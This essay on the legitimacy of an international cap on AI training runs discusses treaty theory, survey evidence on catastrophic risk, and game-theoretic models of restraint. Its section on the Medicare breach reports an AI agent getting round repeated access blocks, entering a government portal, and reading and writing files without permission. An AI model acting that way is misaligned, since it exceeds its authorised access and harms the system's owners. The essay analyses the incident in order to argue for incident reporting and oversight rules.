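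Pavel wants a global constitution set out in a treaty. Lefkowitz's *Is a Global Constitutional Order Possible, or Even Desirable?* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2021) lists what it would contain: constitutional rules, rights for individuals and states, institutions to address global collective action problems, and institutions to interpret and enforce the constitution. Some existing norms, such as the prohibition of genocide, would acquire what Pavel calls a "hierarchical and non-consensual status" above state sovereignty (quoted in Zysset, *On Pavel's Division of Labor*, 2021).

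States would get there gradually, by a process that Pavel takes from Hume. According to Völkerrechtsblog's *A Moral Defense of Robust International Law*, she expects states to begin by coordinating where it suits them, then develop more complex ways to cooperate and settle disputes. Eventually they would value the system enough to comply even when a particular rule went against their interests. For AI, this might begin with a common format for incident reports and end with a cap many years later, which most advocates of a cap think would be too late.

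Pavel has a good answer to a state that values international law but dislikes one of its rules. Her answer is weaker against a state that expects to win the AI race or sees no danger in it. Such a state can say that it gains nothing from this limit and that the rest of international law would survive without it. To argue that the state is still bound, Pavel would have to rely on the comparison with citizens, who may not exempt themselves from a law just because it doesn't benefit them.

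But states are far less equal in power than citizens are. In a country of millions, hardly anyone can defeat the police, so people give up their freedom on roughly equal terms. The United States and China, however, could each resist almost anything the other states did to enforce a cap. Lefkowitz raises a similar difficulty on behalf of realists, who hold that states put their own survival above everything else. Realists need not admire this, but they think advice that ignores it is useless, because no leader will knowingly risk the state's existence to follow it. It would be hard to persuade a government to trust a constitution if it believed superintelligence would determine which states survive.

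Legal pluralists, by contrast, accept international law but oppose a single constitution for the world. One of them, Nico Krisch, argues that people accept new norms more readily when these fit the ones they already hold. Since many people are more loyal to their nation than to the world, several overlapping legal orders may win more acceptance than one. Overlapping orders would be a reasonable way to govern most uses of AI, but a bad way to prevent a catastrophe that any one developer could cause.

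### Christiano on refusals that do not count

Christiano thinks that states share some morally mandatory aims, which every state has a duty to help pursue. He thinks international society differs in this way from a group like the Sierra Club, an American environmental organization that nobody has a duty to join, even if its work is excellent. The aims include peace and security, protection from the worst human rights violations, avoiding environmental disaster, relieving severe poverty, and a decent system of trade. Nearly all states have formally accepted these aims, and they can achieve them only by cooperating.

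Christiano would still have states decide how to cooperate mainly through voluntary agreements. A state may turn down an arrangement because it believes in good faith that the arrangement will not work. Its belief need not be correct, as long as reasonable people can disagree about it, but the state must propose a feasible alternative. A state may not refuse on grounds that are:

- irrational, such as a belief that 97% of well-informed scientists think mistaken;
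- unscrupulous, such as a wish to free ride or to avoid carrying any burden;
- self-defeating, such as a preference for separate rules when the lack of a common rule would defeat the aim for everyone.

A state that refuses on such grounds loses its immunity, so others may press it to join, and perhaps coerce it, if that is proportionate and prudent.

This argument has an advantage over those based on collective action and public goods because it does not require every state to gain. A state that would be worse off under the cap still has no acceptable ground for refusing it if its only objection is that it does not want to bear its share of the burden. The argument also keeps a state with a serious objection from being treated as a free rider.

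Its main weakness is that someone has to decide which refusals are reasonable. Christiano gives this task to the community of states. In a dispute about AI, many of those states would be competing with the state they were judging, and others would depend on it for chips or computing power. Hobbes's warning against arbitrators who stand to gain from one side's victory would apply to them.

### Stilz on the duty to create common institutions

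Stilz accepts much of Christiano's view but gives the duty a different basis, Immanuel Kant's argument that people have a duty to leave the state of nature and set up a common authority, since otherwise each enforces his own opinion of his rights against everyone else. Stilz extends this argument to peoples: just as one person's freedom is limited by the freedom of others, a people's right to govern itself does not include a right to destroy another people's ability to do so. She therefore denies that a rich country's high carbon emissions are an internal matter, because rising seas may deprive island peoples of their homes and political institutions.

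This duty is too vague to act on without further decisions. Governments have to decide whether to limit warming to 1.5°C or 2°C, how much more the rich should do than the poor, and which states to exempt. Peoples who sincerely want to respect one another will give different answers. If one powerful state enforces its answer, it legislates for all the others. Stilz concludes that peoples have a duty to create institutions in which they can settle such questions together.

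A duty not to expose other countries to an AI catastrophe would be equally vague. It would not settle whether the limit should be 10²⁶ operations or three times as many, or whether a model for designing medicines should be exempt. Stilz's argument also differs from Raz's because it does not require the institution to judge these matters better than its members do. It is enough that the members need a common answer and that none of them is entitled to choose it for the rest.

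She argues that an international climate body would be legitimate if it met four conditions:

1. The body is necessary to define and enforce morally mandatory cooperation, which must secure equal self-determination for individuals and peoples.
2. Its laws meet minimal standards of justice.
3. A qualified majority of representatives of the world's peoples authorises it.
4. Its authority is limited, so that peoples can still arrange their institutions according to their own values.

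The limit on authority would matter a great deal for AI, because the technology affects schools, courts, armies, newspapers and most kinds of work. A body that could regulate anything involving AI would soon decide matters that a people should decide for itself. On Stilz's account, the body could restrict training runs that endanger other countries but could not tell France how to use chatbots in its schools.

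Stilz thinks the subjects of a legitimate body must not compete with it, even if they have no duty to obey it. A state that disagreed with a legitimate AI body could therefore argue against its rules, but could not set up a rival organisation to license training runs the body had forbidden.

### Whether AI restraint is a mandatory aim

Christiano's and Stilz's arguments both require the aim to be mandatory, and there is a good case that climate protection is. Nearly every state has joined a treaty on it, and almost all climate scientists agree that people are causing global warming. In July 2025 the International Court of Justice advised that states have a legal obligation to combat climate change, as The Global Observatory's *Whose Responsibility?* (2026) describes. States have no comparable treaty on catastrophic risks from AI, and experts disagree about how large those risks are.

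But states might be bound to restrain AI development even without a treaty, if restraint is needed to meet a duty they already have. It is hard to deny that every state has a duty to help avoid a disaster that would kill people in many countries, whether the cause is a virus, a war or an AI system. Avoiding such disasters arguably falls under peace and security, an aim every UN member has already accepted. A government can share that aim and still reject restraint in AI development as a way to achieve it, just as Christiano allows governments to reject a plan for reducing poverty that they think will fail. To show that restraint is mandatory too, an advocate of the cap would have to establish that the danger is serious and that other measures would not be enough.

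Restraint may also conflict with other mandatory aims. If larger models would help poor countries grow faster or treat more diseases, a cap would delay relief from severe poverty. Climate policy raises the same conflict, and Stilz responds by asking richer states to help poorer ones develop without high emissions. A defender of the AI cap would need some equivalent to this help.

### When a refusal is unreasonable

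Stilz thinks a poor country may reasonably insist on burning coal if it has no other source of power, but not once other countries offer to help it build renewable energy. A poor state might similarly refuse a cap that would leave it permanently dependent on foreign AI companies. It would have a weaker reason to refuse if the leading states offered it cheap and secure access to their models. The offer would have to be reliable, because a state could reasonably object to depending on a service that the United States or China could switch off during a dispute. In any case, few poor states could carry out a run above the cap soon, so coercing them would seldom be proportionate.

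A leading state can do more harm and has fewer excuses. In 1992 President George H. W. Bush opposed global regulation of carbon emissions, saying that "the American way of life is not up for negotiation". Stilz considers this refusal unreasonable because Bush did not even acknowledge the burdens Americans impose on others. A government that rejected a cap simply because it intended to win the AI race would be unreasonable in the same way.

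The American government could give a better reason for refusing. It could argue that national testing would control the danger at a lower cost than the cap, and let other countries examine the results. Reasonable people could disagree about that, so by Christiano's standard the refusal would be permissible. The incident channel that the United States and China have agreed to set up is a less convincing alternative. It may help governments respond to an accident, but it does little to stop a developer from starting a dangerous run.

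A state that fears its rival may want restraint and doubt only that the rival will comply. If it lacks the confidence that an assurance game requires, it could reasonably decline to go first. But Christiano's demand for an alternative means that it should also propose a way to resolve its doubts, such as inspections on equal terms. If it refused inspections too, its position would be self-defeating, because two states that behaved this way would be certain to end up in the race they feared. It could still object to particular terms, for example if inspectors would learn military secrets.

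### A deal between the United States and China

An agreement between the two leading AI powers could probably do more to restrain development than an agreement among all the other states. Some writers on climate policy similarly hope that a few great powers, possibly the United States, the European Union and China, will devise ambitious rules and impose them on everyone else. If such rules solved the problem, the other countries would have no obvious grounds for complaint.

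Stilz thinks states bound by a club of great powers without their consent would have a serious complaint. A benevolent dictator or an occupying army may keep order, protect human rights and provide public goods, but most democratic theorists deny that this gives either legitimate authority, because neither represents the people it rules. The club would also put other peoples in a subordinate position and imply that their judgement about a just solution was not worth having.

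Her objection would not apply to an agreement in which the United States and China each restrained only their own developers, because neither would be ruling anyone else. But suppose the two keep the models they already have, agree not to train larger ones, and threaten to cut off chips to any country that permits a training run above 10²⁶ operations. Brazil and Nigeria would have had no part in choosing that limit, and it could preserve the two leaders' advantage. By Stilz's standard, this arrangement would be illegitimate even if it prevented a catastrophe. The threat would count as interference because it would use a penalty to make other states act on the two powers' judgement instead of their own. A country may be free to choose who it sells chips to, but it needs a further justification for using that freedom to control its customers' AI policy.

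This is hard to accept if the alternative is a catastrophe. Stilz's own account suggests a partial answer. Someone trying to stab another person cannot object that those who hold him back are subjecting him to alien coercion. Similarly, if a country were about to start a training run that would plainly kill people elsewhere, the United States and China could stop it without claiming a right to legislate for the world. This argument would not justify a permanent rule against training runs whose danger reasonable governments dispute.

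### Who must be represented

The two powers would have to submit their rule to the rest of the world for approval to make it legitimate for everyone. Stilz wants a treaty authorised by states that respect basic rights, represent their own people and are willing to cooperate. She requires that the people have some power to revoke their government's authority, though not necessarily through Western-style elections. Where the people have no such power, surrogate representatives, perhaps from civil society groups, should speak for them. This could be awkward for an AI treaty, because if the organisers decided that China's government did not meet the standard and gave its place to Chinese civil society groups, they would lose one of the two signatures that mattered most.

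Major laws would need a qualified majority, such as a majority of peoples in both the richer Global North and the poorer Global South, and would then bind everyone. Stilz prefers this to a worldwide vote of individuals because a scheme to cool the planet might benefit most people but ruin farming in a few countries, and voters elsewhere would know little about the places that suffered. In *Self-Determination and the All-Affected Principle*, she also discusses problems with the principle that everyone affected by a decision should have a right to participate in it. An AI catastrophe could affect everyone alive, so that principle would seem to require giving everyone a say.

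In *Artificial Intelligence and the Political Legitimacy of Global Governance* (2022), the political theorists Eva Erman and Markus Furendal argue that legitimate governance of AI requires at least a minimum of democracy as well as good results. They conclude that much of the existing global governance of AI falls short of this. A secretly negotiated cap would presumably fail their test even if it worked.

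Christiano is more cautious than Stilz about majority rule among states. He fears that it would disrupt the states that still provide most of people's protection, and he thinks each party's power over a decision should be proportionate to its stake in it. That principle is hard to apply to AI because the United States and China have the most to lose from a cap, but every country's survival is at stake if the cap's advocates are right.

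Stilz would enforce climate laws through tariffs and trade sanctions, but only after a public process had shown that a state's refusal was unreasonable. She rules out direct interference in how the state governs its own territory. Even the more optimistic studies she cites find that sanctions produce compliance in only about a third of cases. She thinks sanctions would still be worthwhile for the climate, because they would support cooperation among willing states and gradually weaken the industries that oppose it. A cap on AI development that one developer could defeat would need much better compliance. So although an assembly of the world's peoples would have a stronger claim to make the rule than the United States and China, it would be less able to enforce it.

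### Why companies are different

A company has a much weaker claim to refuse a rule than a people does. People need self-government because they cannot easily escape the state that coerces them, whereas employees and investors choose to join a company like OpenAI and can leave it. Companies do have some rights of their own. Stilz gives the example of a university, which owns its buildings although no student or professor does. But such rights exist within a legal system and do not exempt their holders from it. If Congress banned training runs above 10²⁶ operations, American developers could argue that the ban was foolish or unfair, but they could not reasonably object that they had never consented, since they already have to obey tax and employment laws without consenting to them.

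International rules normally apply to companies through their states. If the United States stayed out of a treaty, binding an American developer to it would therefore depend on binding the United States without its consent, even if binding the company were easy to justify.

Other countries might try to regulate the developer directly. *Extraterritoriality, Climate Change, and National Security* (Ireland-Piper, 2026) discusses Evan Criddle's argument that laws with effects abroad violate self-determination if they subject a people to "uninvited foreign rule". But self-determination does permit such laws when they serve shared legal norms. *Taking salience seriously* (Dennison, 2015) considers whether Dworkin's principle could help hold companies accountable across borders. Both approaches need a practice or norm that many states already share, and states do not yet have one for large training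 runs.

A country can more easily set conditions for companies that want to sell there. A developer that offers its model to French customers has little ground to object to following French law in France. But this gives France little control over a training run in Texas if the developer never releases the model abroad. A company might also move its training from a state that enforces the cap to one that does not, so the second state's consent would matter even if the company had no right to refuse.

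A state's refusal may also reflect its companies' wishes more than its people's. Stilz observes that fossil fuel companies often have great influence over climate policy. A government that rejected a cap only to please two or three AI laboratories would have a weak claim to be defending self-determination. In 2026, though, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were asking for limits while the American government rejected international control. These executives could slow their own companies' work or support a national law, but they could not commit the United States to a treaty.

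## Binding those who think the danger is small

A government may refuse the cap because it disagrees with the cap's supporters about how likely a catastrophe is, how bad it would be, or whether restraint would prevent it. It may also value what the cap would delay more highly than they do, or distrust the body in charge. The coordination argument can hold despite some of these disagreements, because it requires only that each party, by its own estimates, prefer mutual restraint to a race.

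### Which disagreements the coordination argument survives

Whether a state prefers a cap depends on both how likely and how severe it thinks a catastrophe would be. Suppose a state values mutual restraint at 4, with the other payoffs of the two-state race unchanged. If it values a catastrophe at −90, it prefers a cap on both sides to a mutual race as long as it thinks each racer adds more than about 0.53% to the chance of catastrophe. If it values a catastrophe at −45, the threshold is 1%, and at −900 it is about 0.055%. Two governments could differ that much about severity because one counts the future generations that extinction would prevent and the other counts only people now alive. Both could still want the cap, as long as each thinks the danger is above its own threshold.

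Doubt about whether restraint works is a bigger obstacle to agreement. A state may accept that each racer adds 3% to the chance of catastrophe but think the cap would leave the danger unchanged, perhaps because the threat comes from models that already exist. By its own estimates, its payoff would be −1.64 under the cap and −0.7 in a mutual race, so it will refuse the cap however much it fears a catastrophe.

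A government may also agree with its rival about the danger but care more than its rival does about the medicines and growth that a cap would delay. The argument still holds if their priorities differ only slightly, or if other states pay the government enough to make up for its loss.

A state that somewhat distrusts the body may still have reason to accept the cap. Suppose it puts the danger from each racer at 1%, values mutual restraint at 6, and fears that the body would hold it to the cap while its rival raced in secret. It should still prefer the cap to a mutual race if it thinks the chance of this is below about 42%. But better inspections will not reassure a state that suspects the body would serve its rivals' interests.

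### What the surveys found

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal, asserts a "broad consensus in the field" that catastrophe from misaligned AI is a significant threat, but the evidence supports a weaker claim.

The proposal cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, 38% of whom gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI comes to outperform humans at every task. In the same survey, 1,321 people estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Their median estimate was 5% and their mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is much higher because a minority gave very high estimates, and each side can cite a figure that supports its view.

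In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) criticise that survey for treating researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future. In its *FAQ*, AI Impacts, which ran the survey, attributes such doubts about its method to misunderstandings. For their own survey, in summer 2024, O'Donovan and colleagues invited 99,516 people who had published AI papers and analysed 4,260 responses. They asked respondents an open question about the one thing that worried them most. Only 3% named existential risk, while about 11% named malicious use and 9% misinformation. When asked about AI as a whole, 87% thought the benefits outweighed or balanced the risks.

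The 3% figure is easy to misuse because it measures priorities. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5% may still worry most about fraud, which is already happening. The figure is therefore compatible with the 2023 estimates.

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people and received 111 replies, about two-thirds of them from academics. The respondents' beliefs fell into two clusters. People in one saw AI as a controllable tool that will have no goals of its own and that we can always turn off, while people in the other expected advanced systems to develop drives such as self-preservation. Among all respondents, 43% agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks, yet 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them.

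The least worried respondents were also the least familiar with ideas from safety research, and Field takes this as a reason to explain those ideas better. But people may learn about those ideas because they are already worried. Most of the safety researchers in the sample had taken part in the same safety fellowship.

The most recent figures come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys AI experts, the public, and "superforecasters" (people with excellent records in forecasting contests). *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports the results for May and June 2026 and defines a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The experts gave separate estimates for a world where AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030 and one where it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

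| Median expert's chance of an AI-related catastrophe | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The median risk estimate for 2100 is five times as high if AI progress is rapid. Two governments might therefore disagree about the danger mainly because they expect different rates of progress, and they will be able to observe the actual rate over time.

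Medians don't show how much the experts disagree. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) analysed forecasts on all the panel's early questions and attributed about half of the variation to disagreement between experts and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty. Opinion is also changing. Among experts who answered both the first and the eighth rounds, the share who thought AI would most likely be the technology of the century rose from 38% to 53%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The surveys by O'Donovan and colleagues and by Field predate this shift.

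Experts' views on the likelihood of losing control of AI vary widely, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), as reported in Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 examines AI capabilities, risks and safeguards*. More than 100 experts contributed to the report, and 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated a member of its advisory panel.

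### The sceptics' best case

The best-known sceptics are the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to world-changing technologies like electricity and the internet rather than to a separate species. They present this view as a description of current AI, a prediction about its foreseeable future and a recommendation about how to treat it.

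Much of their argument concerns how long AI advances take to reach wide use. Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, describes their three stages: invention, such as a new language model; innovation, which turns the model into a useful product; and diffusion, when people adopt it. They say most advances in generative AI have been inventions, and that the later stages are slower. Narayanan stresses the "big gap between models and products" in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides on the same argument. If dangerous uses must also pass through these stages, people will have time to notice problems and respond.

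Narayanan and Kapoor also think drastic limits could backfire. A cap would concentrate AI in fewer hands, and the world would then depend heavily on those few developers making no mistakes. They would rather build resilience by strengthening the defences and institutions that contain harm from any source. A government persuaded by this could oppose a cap without being complacent, because it mainly doubts that the cap would help.

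The argument does not depend on AI models being weak, either. In 2025, disappointment with OpenAI's GPT-5 model attracted new readers to Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. The newsletter called this strange, because a single product should not change anyone's view of where the technology is heading. It also observed that contradictory worldviews can each seem tautological to the people who hold them. This candid admission from sceptics suggests that more evidence may not bring the two sides together.

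### Imposing risk on other people

Suppose a factory owner sincerely believes his boiler is safe, but his neighbours fear it will explode. His sincerity affects how much we should blame him if it does, but not how much risk his neighbours should have to live with, since the explosion would kill them whatever he believed. Similarly, a government's sincere belief that a large training run is safe does not give it the right to decide how much danger people abroad must accept.

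As with the drunk driver, the argument rests on protection from harm rather than mutual benefit, so the cap's defender no longer has to show that the holdout gains. But the defender now has to show that a run wrongs other people, and that requires an estimate of the danger that does not depend on what either side believes. Under the coordination argument, no such estimate was necessary, because each state's own estimate settled whether it gained.

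The strongest complaint also belongs to different people. The legal scholar George Fletcher argued in 1972 that victims may claim compensation for harm from a risk greater than any they impose in return. Two pilots flying near each other impose similar risks on each other, but a pilot who crashes into a house has endangered someone who posed no such risk to him. By this test, the United States and China have weak complaints against each other while both are racing to develop AI. Australia and Kenya, which have no comparable developers, have a stronger complaint against both.

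One reply is that restraint imposes losses on third parties too. If a capped model would have led to a cancer drug, some patients will die waiting for it. A body that halts a willing developer does more than fail to help these patients, because it blocks help that someone else would have given. This weakens the defence that a cap merely withholds a benefit, whereas a catastrophe would harm people. Like a policeman who stops an ambulance because he doubts its brakes, the body may be right to intervene, but it has to take the patients into account.

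Nozick held that people who forbid a risky activity should compensate those the ban disadvantages. On his view, a society that forbids a man with epilepsy to drive may owe him help with the cost of taxis. States that imposed a cap might similarly owe something to countries that had counted on cheaper medicine or faster growth, though they could not compensate patients who had died without that medicine.

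Almost every useful activity endangers somebody, so a rule that let neighbours veto any risk would end aviation. Frightened neighbours can also be as wrong as a confident owner. On this argument, neither the owner nor the neighbours should make the final decision. Within a country, a court or a planning authority makes it.

States have occasionally created something similar. In 1941 an international tribunal held Canada responsible for fumes from a smelter at Trail, British Columbia, that had damaged farms in Washington State. It ruled that no state may let its territory be used to cause serious injury of this kind in another, if there is "clear and convincing evidence" of the injury. But the farmers could point to dead crops, while nobody can supply that kind of evidence of an AI catastrophe before it happens. Both governments had also agreed to arbitration, which the holdout has not done.

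### The Medicare breach

A smaller harm from AI has already crossed a border. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, after being repeatedly blocked while researching public spending on medicine. It got round the blocks, read non-public files and wrote files to the server, according to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026). Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) reports that the agent was an internal model without the safeguards of the company's public products. OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

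The notice was slow to arrive. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the dates in Australian time:

- On 19 June the agent entered the portal.
- By 12 August OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident, after a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs".
- On 10 September OpenAI emailed an address that the responsible agency, Services Australia, keeps for tips from the public.
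- On 11 September, almost 36 hours later, the agency's staff noticed the email.
- On 15 September they confirmed the weakness in the portal.

The email came 83 days after the breach and 29 days after OpenAI learned of it. The prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email.

Australia had a legitimate complaint, whether or not AI could cause human extinction. An outsider had entered a government system without permission, however safe OpenAI thought the agent was. Australians had no part in the decision to give internet access to an agent without the usual safeguards. Even a government that dismisses superintelligence as fantasy would object if this happened to its own tax office.

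The breach also exposes a gap in the argument that slow diffusion gives society time to adjust. The agent did its damage during internal training and evaluation, before any customer could have adopted it.

However, the breach is poor evidence for the cap. Nothing known about the incident ties it to the size of a training run, and a smaller model with the same freedom might have done the same. The breach supports rules about how companies contain their agents and how soon they warn victims. A sceptic could add that national law may be enough, since the Australian government sought advice on whether anyone had committed an offence and is preparing AI legislation. Australian law can punish a break-in afterwards, but Australian inspectors cannot enter an American laboratory to prevent one.

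### Who needs a common decision?

The third-party argument leaves open who should judge the risk. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron offers an answer that doesn't depend on which side is right. In *Law and Disagreement* (1999), he describes the "circumstances of politics", in which the members of a group feel the need for a common decision but disagree about what it should be. A majority vote gives each member's opinion equal weight. The losers then have reason to respect the result even though they still think it mistaken, because refusing would put their own judgement above everyone else's.

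This would be an attractive way to bind an honest holdout, because nobody would have to call the holdout selfish or irrational. But Waldron assumes that the group feels the need for a common decision, and states disagree about whether one is needed. In September 2026 the Australian prime minister and more than twenty other leaders urged greater oversight of AI in a joint statement (The Queenslander, *Australia joins global calls to rein in AI expansion* (2026)), while Trump rejected calls for countries to rein in AI together (AAP News, *'Wait and see': PM unfazed by Trump call to let AI rip*). Because he denies that this is a matter for a joint vote, holding a vote on the cap would already reject his position, whatever the result.

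The public is divided along similar lines. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose between pairs of hypothetical rules. People in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and Britain tended to prefer international rules to national ones. Chinese respondents preferred national rules, and Americans showed no clear preference. The survey covered AI in workplaces, policing and war, so it is only indirect evidence of opinion on training runs. Still, it suggests that people are least inclined to see a common problem in China and the United States, the two countries that a cap would have to bind.

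A supporter of the cap can reply that leaving each state to decide also imposes a decision on everyone, since Kenyans would have to live with the danger from an American training run whether or not anyone held a vote. This is a good reply, but on its own it would also justify letting the UN set American interest rates, which affect Kenyans too, and few people think the UN should do that. To show that training runs are different, the supporter has to appeal to how grave the harm would be, and so to the estimate of danger that the sceptic disputes.

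Even if states agreed that a vote was needed, they would have to settle who votes. Waldron's argument is about respect for persons, but if every state had one vote, Tuvalu's roughly ten thousand people would have as much say as India's 1.4 billion. Waldron has also argued that governments under international law are more like officials than private citizens, which suggests that the respect is due to the people they act for.

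### Precaution and deference

Supporters of the cap could also argue that uncertainty is a reason for restraint. The Rio Declaration of 1992 holds that when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental harm. Applied to AI, this principle answers the objection that nobody has proved the danger, but it does not show that a cap is cost-effective or that anyone has the right to impose one.

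The case is stronger because extinction is irreversible, whereas governments can lift a cap after five years if it turns out to be unnecessary. It is often worth giving up some benefits to keep a choice open while the evidence improves.

But states fear different irreversible outcomes. An American official may think that a dictatorship with a decisive lead in AI could never be dislodged, and so see racing as the cautious policy. If slowing AI delays a treatment, the deaths of patients waiting for it are also irreversible. Even the same fear can support opposite policies. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert gives a roughly 25% chance that, if AI progress is rapid, at least two of the eight democracies among the ten largest economies will become authoritarian by 2040. One government might respond to that risk by slowing AI down, and another by keeping democracies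 ahead.

In a 2006 article, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner argued that precaution should prevail only when people have little basis for assigning probabilities, care relatively little about the gains they would give up, and face an unacceptable outcome that is a realistic possibility. A worried government might think that AI meets all these conditions. The sceptic would deny that the outcome is realistic, and a poor country might care a great deal about the gains. Gardiner's conditions help to identify what the parties disagree about, but the parties would still have to resolve it.

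They might look to experts for that. Governments often defer to scientists on questions they cannot judge themselves, and the argument from the unilateralist's curse gives a lone dissenter a reason to do so. But the experts surveyed disagree, so there is no single opinion to defer to. It is also unclear which experts should count. People who build models know how they work, forecasters have a record of accurate predictions on other subjects, and safety researchers have thought longest about catastrophe but often chose the field because they were already worried.

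Deference does rule out extreme views. The median expert on the panel gives a 62% chance that by 2050 AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, and the median superforecaster gives 70%. A government that says there is nothing to worry about therefore disagrees with both groups. But a government that expects serious accidents and puts the chance of global catastrophe this century at 2% holds a view that credible people share, and its refusal would be hard to dismiss as unreasonable in Christiano's sense.

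### Rules that sceptics could accept

A sceptic who rejects the cap may still accept rules that are useful regardless of how likely extinction is. Incident notification is the clearest example. A treaty could require governments to make their developers report any unauthorised entry into a foreign system to a contact named by the affected state, perhaps within three days of discovery. Worried states would learn more about dangerous behaviour from these reports, and even sceptical states would benefit from learning of intrusions into their own systems, such as those of a tax office.

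The convention on early notification of nuclear accidents is a good precedent. States adopted it within five months of the Chernobyl disaster of April 1986, which the Soviet Union was slow to disclose. It requires a state to tell others promptly about an accident whose radiation may affect them. Supporters and opponents of nuclear power could both accept it. The convention leaves reporting of nuclear weapons accidents voluntary, and military AI would probably need a similar exception.

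If the duty to report began only when a company discovered an incident, companies would have a reason not to look for one. OpenAI took 54 days to record the Medicare breach, so a rule requiring notice within three days of discovery would still have allowed it to wait until the middle of August. States would therefore need to require monitoring of agents as well as reporting. The planned incident channel between the United States and China would not have helped Australia, which is not part of it. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) offers to work with Australia on how developers and governments disclose such incidents. That offer is useful, but the next victim would still depend on voluntary disclosure.

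A limit on training runs that takes effect only if agreed evidence appears could do more. Suppose, as before, that a state values mutual restraint at 4. Suppose also that large runs are either harmless or dangerous, and that if they are dangerous, each racer adds 3 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe. A sceptical state puts the probability that they are dangerous at one in six, and a worried state puts it at five in six. The expected increase in risk from each racer is then 0.5 percentage points by the sceptical state's estimate and 2.5 by the worried state's.

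| | Sceptic expects | Worried state expects |
|---|---|---|
| No rule, so both race | 4.05 | 0.25 |
| Cap now | 4 | 4 |
| Cap only if evidence of danger appears, always in time | 4.83 | 4.17 |
| Cap only if evidence of danger appears, in time half the time | 4.44 | 2.21 |

A state that sincerely doubts the danger opposes an immediate cap, but it gains from one that applies only if evidence of danger appears. It expects that evidence never to appear, so it expects the rule to impose no burden. If the evidence does appear, the sceptical state will want the cap too, but by then the two states will be in a prisoner's dilemma and unable to rely on each other's promises. It is therefore worth agreeing in advance to a rule with penalties. The coordination argument then applies again, and because the sceptic consents, there is no need to bind it against its will.

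With these numbers, the worried state prefers the conditional rule to an immediate cap only if the warning has at least a 96% chance of coming in time. It prefers the conditional rule to no rule if there is any chance of a timely warning, so it may settle for that rule when the sceptic refuses anything stronger.

States would have to agree on what counts as evidence. A disaster with at least 50 deaths would be easy to recognise, but it would come late, and the first disaster might be the worst. A test result, such as a model repeatedly evading attempts to shut it down, could come earlier but would be easier to dispute. People who see AI as a tool may call the result a software fault, while people who see AI as an agent call it the warning they predicted. States would do best to set the test, the passing score and the consequence of failing before anyone knew which developer would fail.

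Someone must also certify the result. Developers know their models best but have the most to lose from a failed test. The UN's scientific panel may not prescribe policy, and a certificate that automatically triggered a cap would come close to doing so. American and Chinese teams could each run the same test. If each has an independent 10% chance of missing a real danger, a rule that requires both to report it will catch it 81% of the time, and a rule that requires only one report will catch it 99% of the time. The first falls short of the 96% that the worried state wanted. The second would let either team halt its rival with a false report. If each team also had a 10% chance of an honest false alarm, the second rule would raise the chance of acting on one from 1% to 19%.

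Other countries would worry about how the certifiers' own governments used the results. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that on 12 June 2026 the American government suspended all foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. A state that feared similar restrictions might suspect that those governments would use a finding of danger to deny it the technology. It would probably want its own observers at the tests and a guarantee that any limit would apply to the leading countries first.

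A warning also might not come in time. Experts on the panel disagreed about this, and some expected smaller disasters to bring protective rules before a global catastrophe could happen. The Medicare case gives some reason for doubt. The evidence was in OpenAI's records from the first day, but the company took almost eight weeks to find it, and a conditional cap could not have taken effect before then. A faster review would help with incidents of that kind, but not if the first clear evidence of danger were a system that people could no longer stop.

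## Whether a binding body is needed and whether it would be safe

A state that expects the first clear warning to come too late will want restraint to begin now, and it may accept premise 3, that nothing less coercive than a binding body would secure that restraint. The two-state race makes this premise look stronger than it is, because each state in it chooses only once. Real governments can change course every few months, after seeing what their rivals have done.

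### Restraint over many rounds

Suppose two states put the danger at 1% and play the race again and again, with no known last round. In each round a state gets 9 for racing alone, 6 if both restrain and 3.1 if both race. Each restrains until the other races, and then races ever after. Let d be the value a state puts on a gain in the next round, as a fraction of the same gain now. Permanent restraint is worth 6/(1 − d). Cheating brings 9 once and 3.1 in every later round, which is worth 9 + 3.1d/(1 − d). Restraint is at least as good when

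d ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = (9 − 6)/(9 − 3.1) ≈ 0.51.

A state that values the next round's gains at 60% of today's would therefore keep to the cap even if only its rival enforced it. The two states still need enough trust to start cooperating, since racing in every round is also stable.

But d depends on both a state's patience and the chance that there will be a next round. Suppose a state would value a certain next round at 95% of the current one, but thinks there is a 50% chance that someone will win the race permanently before then. Its d falls to 0.475, and it cheats.

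Restraint is harder to sustain if cheating can end the contest. Suppose d is 0.95 and a decisive victory is worth 10 a round forever. Permanent restraint is worth 120, while cheating is worth about 68 if the rival recovers and retaliates. Cheating is therefore the better choice once its chance of bringing a decisive victory exceeds about 40%.

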